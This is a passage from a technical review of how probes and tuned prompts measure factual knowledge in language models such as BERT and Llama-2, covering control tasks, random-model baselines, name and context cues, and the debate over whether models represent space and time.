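These classifiers show that the training facts contain usable patterns, but not that prompts rely on them. To test that, Zhong and colleagues tuned prompts on two altered versions of BERT. In the random model, they replaced all of BERT's weights with random numbers. In the random-embeddings version, they replaced only the token vectors, which BERT uses for both input and output. Neither version can hold facts about named people, so any success beyond luck must come from the training facts.

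| Relation | Hand-written template | OptiPrompt | OptiPrompt, random embeddings | OptiPrompt, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 62.1% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Place of birth | 21.1% | 20.6% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| Continent | 25.4% | 86.3% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Musical genre | 0.8% | 63.6% | 55.4% | 55.3% |
| Occupation | 0.6% | 35.7% | 27.5% | 14.3% |
| Average of 41 relations | 31.1% | 48.6% | 20.3% | 16.6% |

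Tuning raised the continent score from 25.4% to 86.3%, but much of that gain may not be newly uncovered knowledge, because a model without any facts reached 72.3% by learning to answer "Antarctica". On occupation, OptiPrompt beat the random-embeddings version by only eight points. On capitals, almost every country has a different answer, so the training facts were of little use and most of the right answers must have come from BERT.

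Subtracting the random model's average from OptiPrompt's gives 32.0%, almost the same as the hand-written templates' score. Tuning may still have uncovered knowledge that the templates missed, because BERT may know some of the facts that the random model guesses correctly, and the subtraction removes those too. The subtraction may also remove too little, because tuning may exploit the training facts better with a pretrained model than with a random one.

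AutoPrompt provides evidence of the second problem. For six relations, it found prompts that made the pretrained model give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. For occupation, the prompt was the name followed by "supporters studied politicians musician turned ___", and BERT nearly always completed it with "politician". This prompt scored 13.6%, slightly less than always answering "politician" would have. AutoPrompt's score of 0.0% on the random model therefore doesn't show that it learns nothing from the labels.

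AutoPrompt excludes proper nouns and the answers themselves from its prompts to prevent this, but that was not enough. Even a small change of wording can have a similar effect. With the hand-written template "[subject] has the position of ___", BERT answered "bishop" for 9.5% of subjects. A version chosen with training facts added "a" before the blank, and the share rose to 50.9%. "Bishop" was the correct answer for 27.3% of subjects.

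The random model is more useful for comparing language models. On a version of LAMA with answers that suit several models, OptiPrompt scored 52.7% with BERT-large and 50.8% with BERT-base. It scored 19.3% with a random model the size of BERT-large and 19.9% with one the size of BERT-base. BERT-large's small lead therefore probably does not come from learning the training labels better. Zhong and colleagues suggest that BERT-large may store 1 or 2% more of the facts.

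Training on balanced answers would remove the reward for favouring one of them, but it may introduce a different error. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023) studied finetuning on facts, which changes the model's own weights. When an entity that the model had treated as rare appeared as a training answer, the model began to give that answer to many unrelated questions, an effect the paper calls "frequency shock". A balanced training set makes rare answers as common as the rest, so it could cause the same problem.

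### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into facts that the training data could predict and facts that it apparently could not. They trained all the weights of the two damaged versions of BERT on the training facts, which usually gave higher scores than tuning a prompt. They counted a fact as easy if either of these models or naive Bayes got it right, which put 10,546 facts in the easy set and the other 23,493 in the hard set.

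| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Hand-written and paraphrased | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Tuning helped mostly on the easy facts. AutoPrompt beat the hand-written templates by 26.7 points on those facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt beat them by 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that it retrieved more of the facts stored in BERT.

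A correct answer on a hard fact does not prove that BERT recalled it. A fact counts as hard if three particular models failed to predict it, and a fourth might have succeeded. The damaged versions of BERT also lack everything that the real one knows about language. When asked where Francis Hagerup worked, OptiPrompt correctly answered "Oslo", while AutoPrompt answered "Copenhagen". BERT may have learned where Hagerup worked, or it may have recognised a Norwegian name and answered with a capital city because the prompt had been trained to produce one. Neither damaged model could have used that second strategy, so the fact would count as hard either way.

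The hard set is also unfair to tuned prompts in some relations. A model that always gives the most common training answer gets every question with that answer right, so these questions all go into the easy set, and the hard set contains only questions for which the common answer is wrong. For musical instruments, OptiPrompt scored 88.1% on the easy facts and 1.4% on the hard ones, while the hand-written template scored 7.8% and 7.5%. BERT could produce the right instrument for at least some of the musicians in the hard set, but OptiPrompt had biased it toward the common answer. In another example of this bias, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

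### Control tasks

A tester can also keep the language model intact and randomise the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced this method for probes of grammar. In their control task, each distinct word receives a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. The label has nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict it only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

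selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to limit overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity.

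Control labels must be drawn at random in about the same proportions as the real labels. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang drew them from the real distribution of tags, so a common tag was about as common in the control task. They say the exact distribution "isn't crucial", which is reasonable for 45 tags but not for a yes-or-no attribute with a dominant answer. If 90% of people are alive and the tester draws control labels by tossing a coin, a probe that always gives the more common label scores 90% on the real task and 50% on the control. Its selectivity is 40 points, though it has learned only the class prior.

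### A control task for a living-or-dead probe

Suppose a dataset has three passages about each of 2,000 people, 90% of whom are alive. The tester gives each person a random label, which is "alive" with probability 0.9, and uses it for all three passages. The tester then puts 400 people in the test set and the rest in the training set.

The control probe may memorise every label in the training set, but this does not help it predict the labels of the 400 new people, which are independent of their activations and of everyone else's labels. Its best strategy is to always predict "alive", which is right about 90% of the time. This share has a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points across random draws, so the tester should average over several draws. If the probe trained on the real labels scores 94%, its selectivity is four points, which equals its lead over the majority baseline.

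The control score can also be lower than 90%, which makes selectivity misleadingly large. If the control probe overfits and answers "dead" for a random tenth of the new people, it scores 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). With balanced class weights, it may answer "dead" for half of them and score 50%. The real probe's selectivity would then be 12 or 44 points, even though it still beats always answering "alive" by four points. A tester should therefore compare the real probe with the higher of the control score and the majority baseline.

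The result is very different if the tester splits the passages at random, so that most people appear in both sets. Hewitt and Liang point out that a control probe can at best get every repeated word right and do as well as chance on the others. For people and an uneven label, the limit is:

best control accuracy ≈ s + (1 − s) · m

Here s is the share of test passages about someone who is also in the training set, and m is the majority baseline. When 80% of the passages go to the training set, s is about 0.96, so the limit is 0.96 + 0.04 × 0.9, or 99.6%. Possible results for the two splits might be:

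| Split | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity | Lead over majority baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same people in both sets | 99% | 98% | 1 point | 9 points |
| Different people | 94% | 90% | 4 points | 4 points |

When the same people appear in the training and test sets, the probe can memorise real labels as well as random ones, so its 99% accuracy is little evidence about the language model. The low selectivity is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that the activations lack the information. A probe that could score 94% on new people may still score only one point higher than a control that has memorised nearly everyone. Splitting the data by person, so that nobody appears in both sets, removes the problem.

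*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) omits control tasks because its probes, which count letters in words, are tested only on words absent from the training set, so memorising words would give only chance accuracy. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), the training and test sets for the grammar tasks contain the same words, so the control probe can score high by memorising them. The sets for the tasks on word and phrase frequency have no items in common, so memorising does not help. Selectivity therefore subtracts the accuracy gained by memorising in the grammar tasks but little more than chance accuracy in the frequency tasks, which makes it hard to compare between the two.

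### Shuffled labels in practice

In several studies, the control score reproduces a baseline that was already known. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict whether two countries share a border. The probes were 81 to 87% accurate with real labels and 49 to 52% accurate with shuffled labels, so selectivity was about the same as the lead over the 50% chance level. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes with three possible labels averaged 33.2% after shuffling. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control scores on three artificial tasks were within about 0.2 points of the baselines, which were 50.0%, 24.2% and 17.7%.

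These controls are still worth running as a check for mistakes. If a control probe clearly beats the majority baseline on a supposedly entity-disjoint split, the same person may be in both the training and test sets under two spellings. But passing the check is weak evidence about the language model, since a probe that relied entirely on a surface cue would pass too.

In the border task, the control can miss a pattern that the probe learned from its training labels. A random split of country pairs usually puts the same country in both the training and test sets. A probe could learn from the training pairs that Russia has many neighbours and Iceland has none, then use this on new pairs. Shuffling the labels over pairs destroys that pattern, so the control score stays near 50% whether or not the real probe relied on it.

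For facts about entities, high selectivity is weaker evidence that the activations encode the target property than Barez and colleagues suggest. Random labels remove every regularity in the answers, including those that a probe could learn from names alone. On LAMA's questions about manufacturers, a control with random answers would probably score close to the class prior of 8.9%, which would give OptiPrompt, at 87.3%, a selectivity of nearly 80 points. Yet a fully trained BERT with random embeddings scored 80.0%, so OptiPrompt beat what can be learned from the training names by only about seven points. Zhong and colleagues randomised the model's inputs instead of the labels to preserve the regularities in the answers.

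### When two controls disagree

Random labels and random models can also rank probes in opposite orders. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, compared two ordinary probes of GPT-2 with a tuned prompt, a set of trained vectors placed before the input. They tested all three on parts of speech:

| Test | Tuned prompt | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels, pretrained GPT-2 | 94.3% | 94.0% | 89.6% |
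| Random labels, pretrained GPT-2 | 74.5% | 69.6% | 48.8% |
| Selectivity | 19.8 points | 24.4 points | 40.8 points |
| Real labels, random GPT-2 | 13.1% | 47.9% | 38.8% |
| Random labels, random GPT-2 | 7.7% | 45.7% | 35.8% |

The tuned prompt is the worst of the three by selectivity, because it learned the random labels best. It seems to be the best when tested on a random GPT-2, where it barely beat the majority baseline of 12.6% while the ordinary probes learned a good deal of the task.

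Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to control tasks' assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. If that were true, the control score should be about the same on any model, but the tuned prompt's score fell from 74.5% to 7.7% when they randomised GPT-2. A pretrained model makes it easy to tell words apart, which helps a probe memorise a label for each one. A high control score may therefore partly reflect the activations, and comparing selectivity between two language models can be misleading.

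Li and colleagues' conclusion that the tuned prompt learns little by itself is less secure. AutoPrompt also failed on a random model, yet it learned the common answers with a pretrained one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that random weights may make the prompt harder to train, in which case its low score would reflect that difficulty rather than how little it learns by itself. For a factual probe, an entity-disjoint split avoids the dispute over memorisation, because memorising random labels for some people doesn't help a probe predict the labels of new people.

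### Shuffling labels within groups

A better control keeps a suspected shortcut and removes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) provides a good example, although its labels are not facts about entities. Mehrafarin and Konstas let a model reason step by step, copied its activation at one step into a run that had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was then correct. Their probes predicted this outcome from the activation. Only 17% of the copied activations led to a correct answer for Llama 3.1 8B, and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

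Early steps succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by estimating how far the reasoning has progressed. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls to test this. In the first, they gave all activations at the same step one random label, drawn to preserve the overall success rate. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same step. This keeps each step's exact success rate, but the labels no longer show which activations at that step succeeded.

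For Llama, the real probes had an average ROC AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 for the first control and 0.552 for the second. Success rates at each step therefore explain only a small part of the real probes' performance. The real probe beat the second control in all 50 combinations of model and task, although its AUC was only 0.04 higher for Qwen on a task about judging causes.

The same design would suit a probe for politicians. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people appear in political news, and 80 of them are politicians, compared with only 20 of the other 800. Shuffling the labels across all 1,000 people gives a control ROC AUC of 0.5. If the tester shuffles labels only within each group, a control probe that detects whether someone appears in political news can reach 0.83. A real probe with a ROC AUC of 0.88 would beat the first control by 0.38 but the second by only 0.05.

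Accuracy would not reveal this cue at all. Even in political news, most people are not politicians, so the control probe does best by answering "no" for everyone, which gives it 90% accuracy with either kind of shuffle.

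## Can a probe succeed on balanced labels without knowing the individual entity?

A dataset can have equal numbers of politicians and other people and still let a probe score well without any knowledge of who they are. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people appear after text about an election, 300 after text about a film or a football match, and 400 after text that suggests no occupation. The labels might be balanced overall but not within these groups:

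| Preceding text | People | Politicians | Others | Correct if the probe follows the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 300 | 270 | 30 | 270 |
| Film or football | 300 | 30 | 270 | 270 |
| Neither | 400 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 740 |

A probe that used only this cue would score 74%, while always giving the same answer scores 50%. The best accuracy available from a cue c alone is:

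accuracy = Σ P(c) · max P(y | c)

Here P(c) is the share of people with cue value c, and max P(y | c) is the share of those people who have their group's most common label. In the example, 60% of people have a cue that is right 90% of the time and 40% have none, so the sum is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. The sum is the average of the groups' majority baselines, weighted by group size.

Measures that correct for prevalence do not correct for such a cue. If the probe guesses at random when there is no cue, its balanced accuracy is also 0.74, and its ROC AUC is 0.84. An entity-disjoint split doesn't help either, because the cue works just as well for new people.

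The cue also makes a good score weaker evidence that the activations reveal each person's occupation. Suppose they reveal it for a share k of the people, regardless of cue, and the probe follows the cue for everyone else. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k) × 0.74, so a score of 80% implies a k of 0.23. Using the 50% baseline instead of 0.74 would give an estimate of 0.60. The 60 people whose cue is misleading provide the clearest evidence, because a cue-only probe gets all of them wrong, while a probe with a k of 0.23 gets about 14 right.

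### Names that contain or suggest the answer

A model can sometimes guess an attribute from the entity's name. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) lists BERT-base's answers for the native language of five French-speaking actors. BERT answered French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez, Albanian for Orane Demazis and English for Annick Alane. Jean is a typical French name, so the one correct answer is weak evidence that BERT had learned anything about Marais.

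To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues removed questions with helpful names from LAMA and called the rest LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". Their first filter deleted every question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___". It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers, the relation that naive Bayes predicted so well from the tokens of product names.

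The second filter applied to questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death. BERT completed a sentence such as "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___" for each part of a person's name. If the correct answer to the original question was among BERT's top three suggestions for any part, the filter deleted the question. This removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

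| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-large | E-BERT-replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LAMA | 29.2% | 30.6% | 29.1% |
| After the first filter | 22.3% | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| After both filters (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 28.2% |

E-BERT-replace is a version of BERT-base that receives a single vector for the subject instead of the subject's name. A separate method learned this vector from Wikipedia, so the input does not contain the name's spelling. The model's score hardly changed, which suggests that the remaining questions are not simply about more obscure subjects.

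BERT-base's nine-point fall does not directly measure how often it guessed. BERT may have learned that Marais spoke French, but the filter deletes the question because a correct answer would not prove that BERT knew it. The second filter also relies on BERT's own associations, so it penalizes BERT more than models with different associations. However, the first filter, which depends only on spelling, accounts for seven of the nine points. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists six later models designed to hold more facts, whose T-REx scores were also six to nine points lower on LAMA-UHN.

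A probe can succeed on balanced labels without knowing the individual entity. Even if a test had equal numbers of French, Italian and Spanish speakers, their names would suggest which language each person speaks.

### What the surname token still carries

The Wikidata probes of Gurnee and colleagues read activations only at the surname, but attention can carry cues there from the rest of the passage. In a passage that ends with "Margaret Thatcher", a probe for sex could rely on the first name or on an earlier "she" or "her husband".

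Text can also hint at the other attributes. "The late" or a pair of dates in brackets suggests that someone is dead, "the striker" suggests an athlete, and a mention of Senate Republicans suggests a party. A probe that picks up these words measures how well the model follows a text rather than what it has stored about the person. This matters less for the study's original purpose, which was to find neurons that respond to such features, wherever the information comes from.

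Giving the model only the name, as in the basketball task, removes the surrounding text but keeps the first name. To measure the effect of the text, a tester can keep the passage and replace the person with an invented one of the same sex. If a probe for politicians is 92% accurate with real names and 89% accurate with invented ones, most of its success comes from the passage. A harder test puts an actor's name at the end of a passage about the Senate, so that the passage suggests a different answer from the person's real occupation.

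*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) found that probes for a related task did not rely mainly on telltale words. The researchers trained linear probes to recognise which of 16 relations a sentence expresses, such as "child" or "crosses", from five examples of each. The probes used the outputs of individual attention heads just before the model wrote the second entity's name. Because the probes were linear, the researchers could divide each prediction into contributions from individual input tokens.

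In all four models, these contributions correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with a list of the words most characteristic of each relation in the training examples. Only 5 to 8% of the wrong predictions depended strongly on those words. In a sentence about a bridge over a river, for example, both "crosses" and "bridge" contributed to the prediction, although only "crosses" expresses the relation.

Popovič and Färber conclude that such cues contribute but do not dominate. That seems right for their task, though nearly half of the positive evidence came from characteristic words, and word lists based on five examples are noisy. They also looked for strong dependence on these cues only among errors, whereas a useful shortcut mostly produces correct answers. The result provides little evidence about a probe for sex or living status, where a single pronoun or date may be enough to predict the label.

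### Correlated attributes and fame

A probe can also detect a different attribute that correlates with the label. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that separated the players of one sport from other athletes. They then calculated each neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary, over many occurrences of that token. Most neurons responded to anything related to their sport, but the ice hockey neuron appeared to respond to Canada.

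Suppose a dataset has 500 hockey players, 300 of them Canadian, and 500 other athletes, 25 of them Canadian. A probe that answers "hockey" for every Canadian and "not hockey" for everyone else is right 77.5% of the time. Such a probe may have picked up each athlete's nationality, which is a true fact about them, but not their sport.

Fame can act as a cue if one class is better known than the other, as when a tester compares heads of government with little-known footballers. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) found that models answer questions about an entity more accurately when it occurs more often in their training text. They tested answers rather than activations, but a model that has learned more about famous people probably also has different activations for them. A probe could then separate the classes by how familiar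 the names are. Limiting the Wikidata datasets to three passages per name does not prevent this.

### The claim that models represent space and time

Researchers disagree most about what such cues can explain for places and dates. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through Llama-2 models of several sizes. They trained linear probes on last-token activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each person's year of death. They also built datasets of places in the United States and New York, works of art, and news headlines.

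Gurnee and Tegmark measured success with R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average. Always predicting the average therefore scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. On Llama-2-70B, the probes reached 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for historical figures. They took this as evidence that models learn coherent representations of the world rather than just "an enormous collection of superficial statistics".

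They recognised that group membership could produce the same result. If the activations only recorded which country a place is in, a probe could learn each country's average coordinates from its training labels and put every place there, so the map would come from the probe. To test this, they removed one country at a time from the training data and tested the probe on places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random predictions score 0.5.

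For Llama-2-70B, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the probe had no training examples from the country being tested. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not the right location. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119), perhaps because the neighbouring centuries were still in the training data. Probes also worked fairly well on types of place missing from their training data. Neural network probes were hardly better than linear ones.

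Gurnee and Tegmark call the country test weak evidence, because the model might represent larger or smaller regions that cross national borders. The place names can also reveal the location. About a quarter of the world places came with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark changed these to the form "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the probe would not read the activation at the name of a state. But the model still processes "Iowa" before "County", so attention can pass information about the state to the activation the probe reads.

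### What fixed word vectors can do

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the same places and historical figures using static word vectors instead of a language model. A word's static vector is the same in every sentence and summarises which other words it tends to appear near. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on these averages.

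A second baseline used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, learned from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. This vector belongs to one particular place or person, even if others share the name. The table compares the methods on entities that have such a vector:

| Input to the probe | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Year of death: R² | Median error |
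|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words in the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

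Averaged word vectors reached about half to two-thirds of the maximum R². The entity vectors roughly matched Pythia-2.8B on places and Llama-2-7B on years of death. Even the starting vector for the last token of a place name, before any attention, reached an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude in Llama-2-7B.

Ordinary words can carry information about a place's longitude without stating it, because usage varies by region. The names of eastern places had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while those of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities.

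Barenholtz also calculated how accurate predictions based only on group membership could be. Assigning each place the average coordinates of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, better than any of the probes. For historical figures, knowing only the century gives an R² that rounds to 1.00. A high R² on these datasets therefore cannot show that a model has a detailed map or timeline.

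The probes did much worse within groups. For places in the same country, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.06 for GloVe. For people who died in the same century, no method in the main comparison exceeded 0.12. Barenholtz concludes that most of the transformers' advantage comes from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century.

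Another of Barenholtz's results shows that Llama-2's activations contained more detailed information than this. After removing everything in the activations that a linear map could predict from the country, Barenholtz trained a new probe on what was left. Its correlation with true latitude within countries was 0.55, higher than the original probe's. Also removing what the static word vectors could predict lowered the correlation only to 0.46. The original probe probably made little use of this information because mistakes between countries add much more to squared error than mistakes within them. Some of the information may still be group membership on a smaller scale, such as which state a county is in.

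The comparison has other limits. Each entity vector is already matched to the correct place, while a language model has to infer the place from its name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which was the source of the place names. A probe with an R² of 0.79 can still make large errors, and the median error for places was three times as large with entity vectors as with Llama-2. Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, while the original study went up to 70 billion parameters.

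When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, every method did worse than always predicting the average. This was harder than leaving out one country because the probe could not rely on nearby places. With whole periods of history left out, Llama-2-7B reached an R² of 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors tested scored below zero. The language models' advantage is small, but knowing the century labels in the training data is of little use on this test.

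### Why word statistics contain a map

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why fixed word vectors contain positions. They assume that how often two words occur near each other depends on their overall frequencies and on the distance between the things they name:

P(i, j) = P(i) · P(j) · C(distance between i and j)

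The distance between two dates, for example, is the number of years separating them. Word vectors trained on such text provably vary in waves along the underlying scale. The slow waves give a rough position and the faster ones add detail, so a weighted sum of enough waves can recover a date.

For points on a loop, such as the months of the year, they also derive the amplitude of each wave. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the nth wave has an amplitude of about √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)), where σ is how far the association between words extends. The amplitude shrinks as n grows, so the slowest waves are the largest. This is consistent with Barenholtz's tests, in which static vectors gave rough positions but little detail.

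The theory partly supports both sides of the dispute. A linear probe can recover coordinates from counts of which words occur together, so successful decoding does not require the network to build a map. But the vectors reflect a continuous position rather than a set of unrelated country labels. Karkada and colleagues also found that the circular arrangement of the months survived when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Many other words vary with the seasons, and their statistics were enough to preserve the circle.

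Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a representation of the world. If a weighted sum of the activations only has to give a place's coordinates, then static word vectors also represent the world to some degree. A high R² is not enough to establish a representation if the term means something more than associations between words.

### Knowledge of groups and knowledge of individuals

Knowing what a name suggests is knowledge about the world. Someone who has never heard of Daniel Ceccaldi might guess from his name that he speaks Italian, and the same guess would be right for many people with similar names. Learning such regularities makes a model more useful, but it is a mistake to report a probe result that relies on them as knowledge of Ceccaldi himself.

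Knowledge of a group is the information in P(y | c), the distribution of answers among entities with the same cue, and knowledge of an individual is whatever improves the prediction once the cue is known. The averaged word vectors in Barenholtz's study contain mostly group knowledge, because they reflect only the words in the name. The entity vectors also contain knowledge of individuals, since the text around links to an article can reveal where that particular place is. Switching from averaged word vectors to entity vectors trained on the same text raised R² from 0.61 to 0.79 for latitude and from 0.65 to 0.80 for year of death. So a language model that only matches the entity vectors may still contain a good deal of information about individuals.

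A tester can also ask about the same individual under a different name. Nishida and colleagues built a dataset of 14,672 facts whose subjects appear under their usual names and under others, such as pseudonyms, abbreviations and common misspellings. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as "DJ" but answered "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. It gave the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro but the right one when he was called "Pepillo II".

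Across 13 models, answers changed least when the spelling of a name differed slightly, and more when the name was replaced with an alias or abbreviation. Consistent answers for "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee" are weak evidence that a model has learned about the individual, because both spellings contain the same cues. Pseudonyms are more informative, but only when the model answers correctly for both names. A wrong answer for the pseudonym Jack Back may only mean that Pythia had not learned who uses it.

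An entity's total frequency across all its names often helped predict accuracy, even after controlling for the frequency of the name used in the question. Nishida and colleagues conclude that what models learn about a person depends partly, but not entirely, on the particular name. This suggests that the models hold some knowledge of individuals, although famous people may also have names with more informative associations.

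### Matched negatives and cue-only baselines

If a tester suspects a particular cue, the most direct remedy is to choose negatives with the same cue as the positives. In the example of 1,000 people, the tester would keep 30 politicians and 30 others in each of the first two groups, and all 400 people whose text suggests no occupation. The cue then no longer predicts the label, so a probe that follows it scores 50%. The probe that scored 80% on the full dataset, with a k of 0.23, would score about 62% on the 520 people who remain.

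Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) show in *Same Entity, Different Script* how much the choice of negatives can matter. They tested whether models recognise that two names belong to the same person, using 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, one in the Latin alphabet and one in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. Each pair had a counterpart with the names of two different people, so the labels were balanced. The two people nearly always shared an occupation, which ruled out occupation as a cue.

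A probe trained on Qwen2.5-7B's activations for the Latin names and tested on the Devanagari ones had a balanced accuracy of 0.925 with Marathi questions. A classifier that used only five features of the spelling, such as the names' length difference and the share of characters they had in common, scored 0.933 without any language model. Most of the matching pairs were longer and shorter versions of the same name, so similar spelling was usually enough to identify a match.

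Gopal and colleagues then chose new negatives whose names were about as similar as those in the matching pairs, and retrained both classifiers:

| Negatives | Probe | Spelling only | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same occupation | 0.925 | 0.933 | −0.008 (−0.033 to 0.017) |
| Same occupation, similar names | 0.908 | 0.796 | 0.112 (0.067 to 0.163) |

The activations therefore contained information that the five spelling features did not, but the first set of negatives had hidden it. The second set was still imperfect, because only 25 of the 120 test pairs had a closely matched negative and the spelling classifier's accuracy remained well above 50%. The 18 matching pairs with the least similar names are the best test of whether the model has information about the person. The probe was right on only 39% of them, and the spelling classifier on 22%.

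A cue-only baseline like this spelling classifier is useful even when matching is impossible. The tester trains a classifier on only the suspected cue, using the same people the probe was trained on, and compares the two on the same test set. For an occupation probe, the inputs could be first name, nationality, Wikipedia page views, or the model's activations for the passage with the person's name replaced by an invented one. Combining the cues gives a stronger baseline than testing each one separately, since a probe can combine them too.

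The probe's lead over the baseline is still an inexact measure of what the model has stored about individuals. The lead is too large if the baseline misses part of the cue. For example, five features do not capture everything about spelling, and an average of word vectors ignores word order. The lead is too small if the model has stored facts that the cue also predicts, as it may have for Jean Marais. The second problem does not arise for people whose cue suggests the wrong answer, so a tester should report accuracy on them separately, even if there are only a few.

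## Does the model store and use what a probe can read?

Suppose a probe for politicians does well on balanced labels, on people it was not trained on, and even on people whose names and surrounding text suggest the wrong answer. The activations then contain information about who is a politician. A tester who goes on to say that the model "knows" these people's occupations could mean any of four things:

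| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Why balanced labels are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable: a probe can read the attribute from the activations | The probe beats the class prior and every known surface cue on new people | Cues can still differ between two classes of equal size |
| Stored: the information comes from the model's weights | The probe still works when nothing in the prompt reveals the fact | A passage can give the answer away at any split |
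| Used: the model's computation depends on the information | Changing the information changes the model's answer in the expected way | The split describes the dataset, not the computation |
| Expressed: the model can state the fact when asked | The model answers correctly in several wordings, more often than a constant answer would | The probe's answer is not the model's answer |

*What do your logits know?* (2026) treats it as well established that probing measures whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. *LUMOS* (2026) says that probing studies rarely check what a model's training data contained.

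### Memory or prompt?

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to detect whether a model's answer came from its weights or from the prompt. They picked named entities from Wikipedia passages and tested in three ways whether the model could recall each entity without the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to complete a sentence about the entity from memory. Otherwise, they left the name in, so the model had to read it from the passage.

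At the last token of the answer, linear probes that combined all layers reached a macro F1 of 0.94 to 0.96 on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers that used only the text reached 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains part of the result but not most. Label imbalance was a minor issue. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio of memory to prompt examples was about 5:3, so always answering "memory" would give a macro F1 of 0.38.

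Label balance matters more in their tests on other datasets. Every answer in the SQuAD test set came from the prompt, and every answer in WebQuestions came from memory. A probe that always predicted "memory" would score 100% on WebQuestions and 0% on SQuAD, so neither accuracy is very informative alone. For Llama, the probe scored 0.955 and 0.977 on the two datasets, which average to a balanced accuracy of 0.966.

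A probe could reach even that figure by detecting whether the prompt contains a passage, because SQuAD questions come with one and WebQuestions do not. Brink and colleagues checked this by pairing questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not just detecting a passage. Performance fell when an unrelated passage happened to contain the right answer, to 0.72 for a linear probe and 0.54 for a small neural network. This suggests that both had partly learned to check whether the answer appeared in the prompt.

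A probe of this kind could show whether the model took a person's occupation from the surrounding text or from its weights. Even when information comes from the weights, the model may not have learned it about that person, because it could be guessing from a cue such as a French-sounding name.

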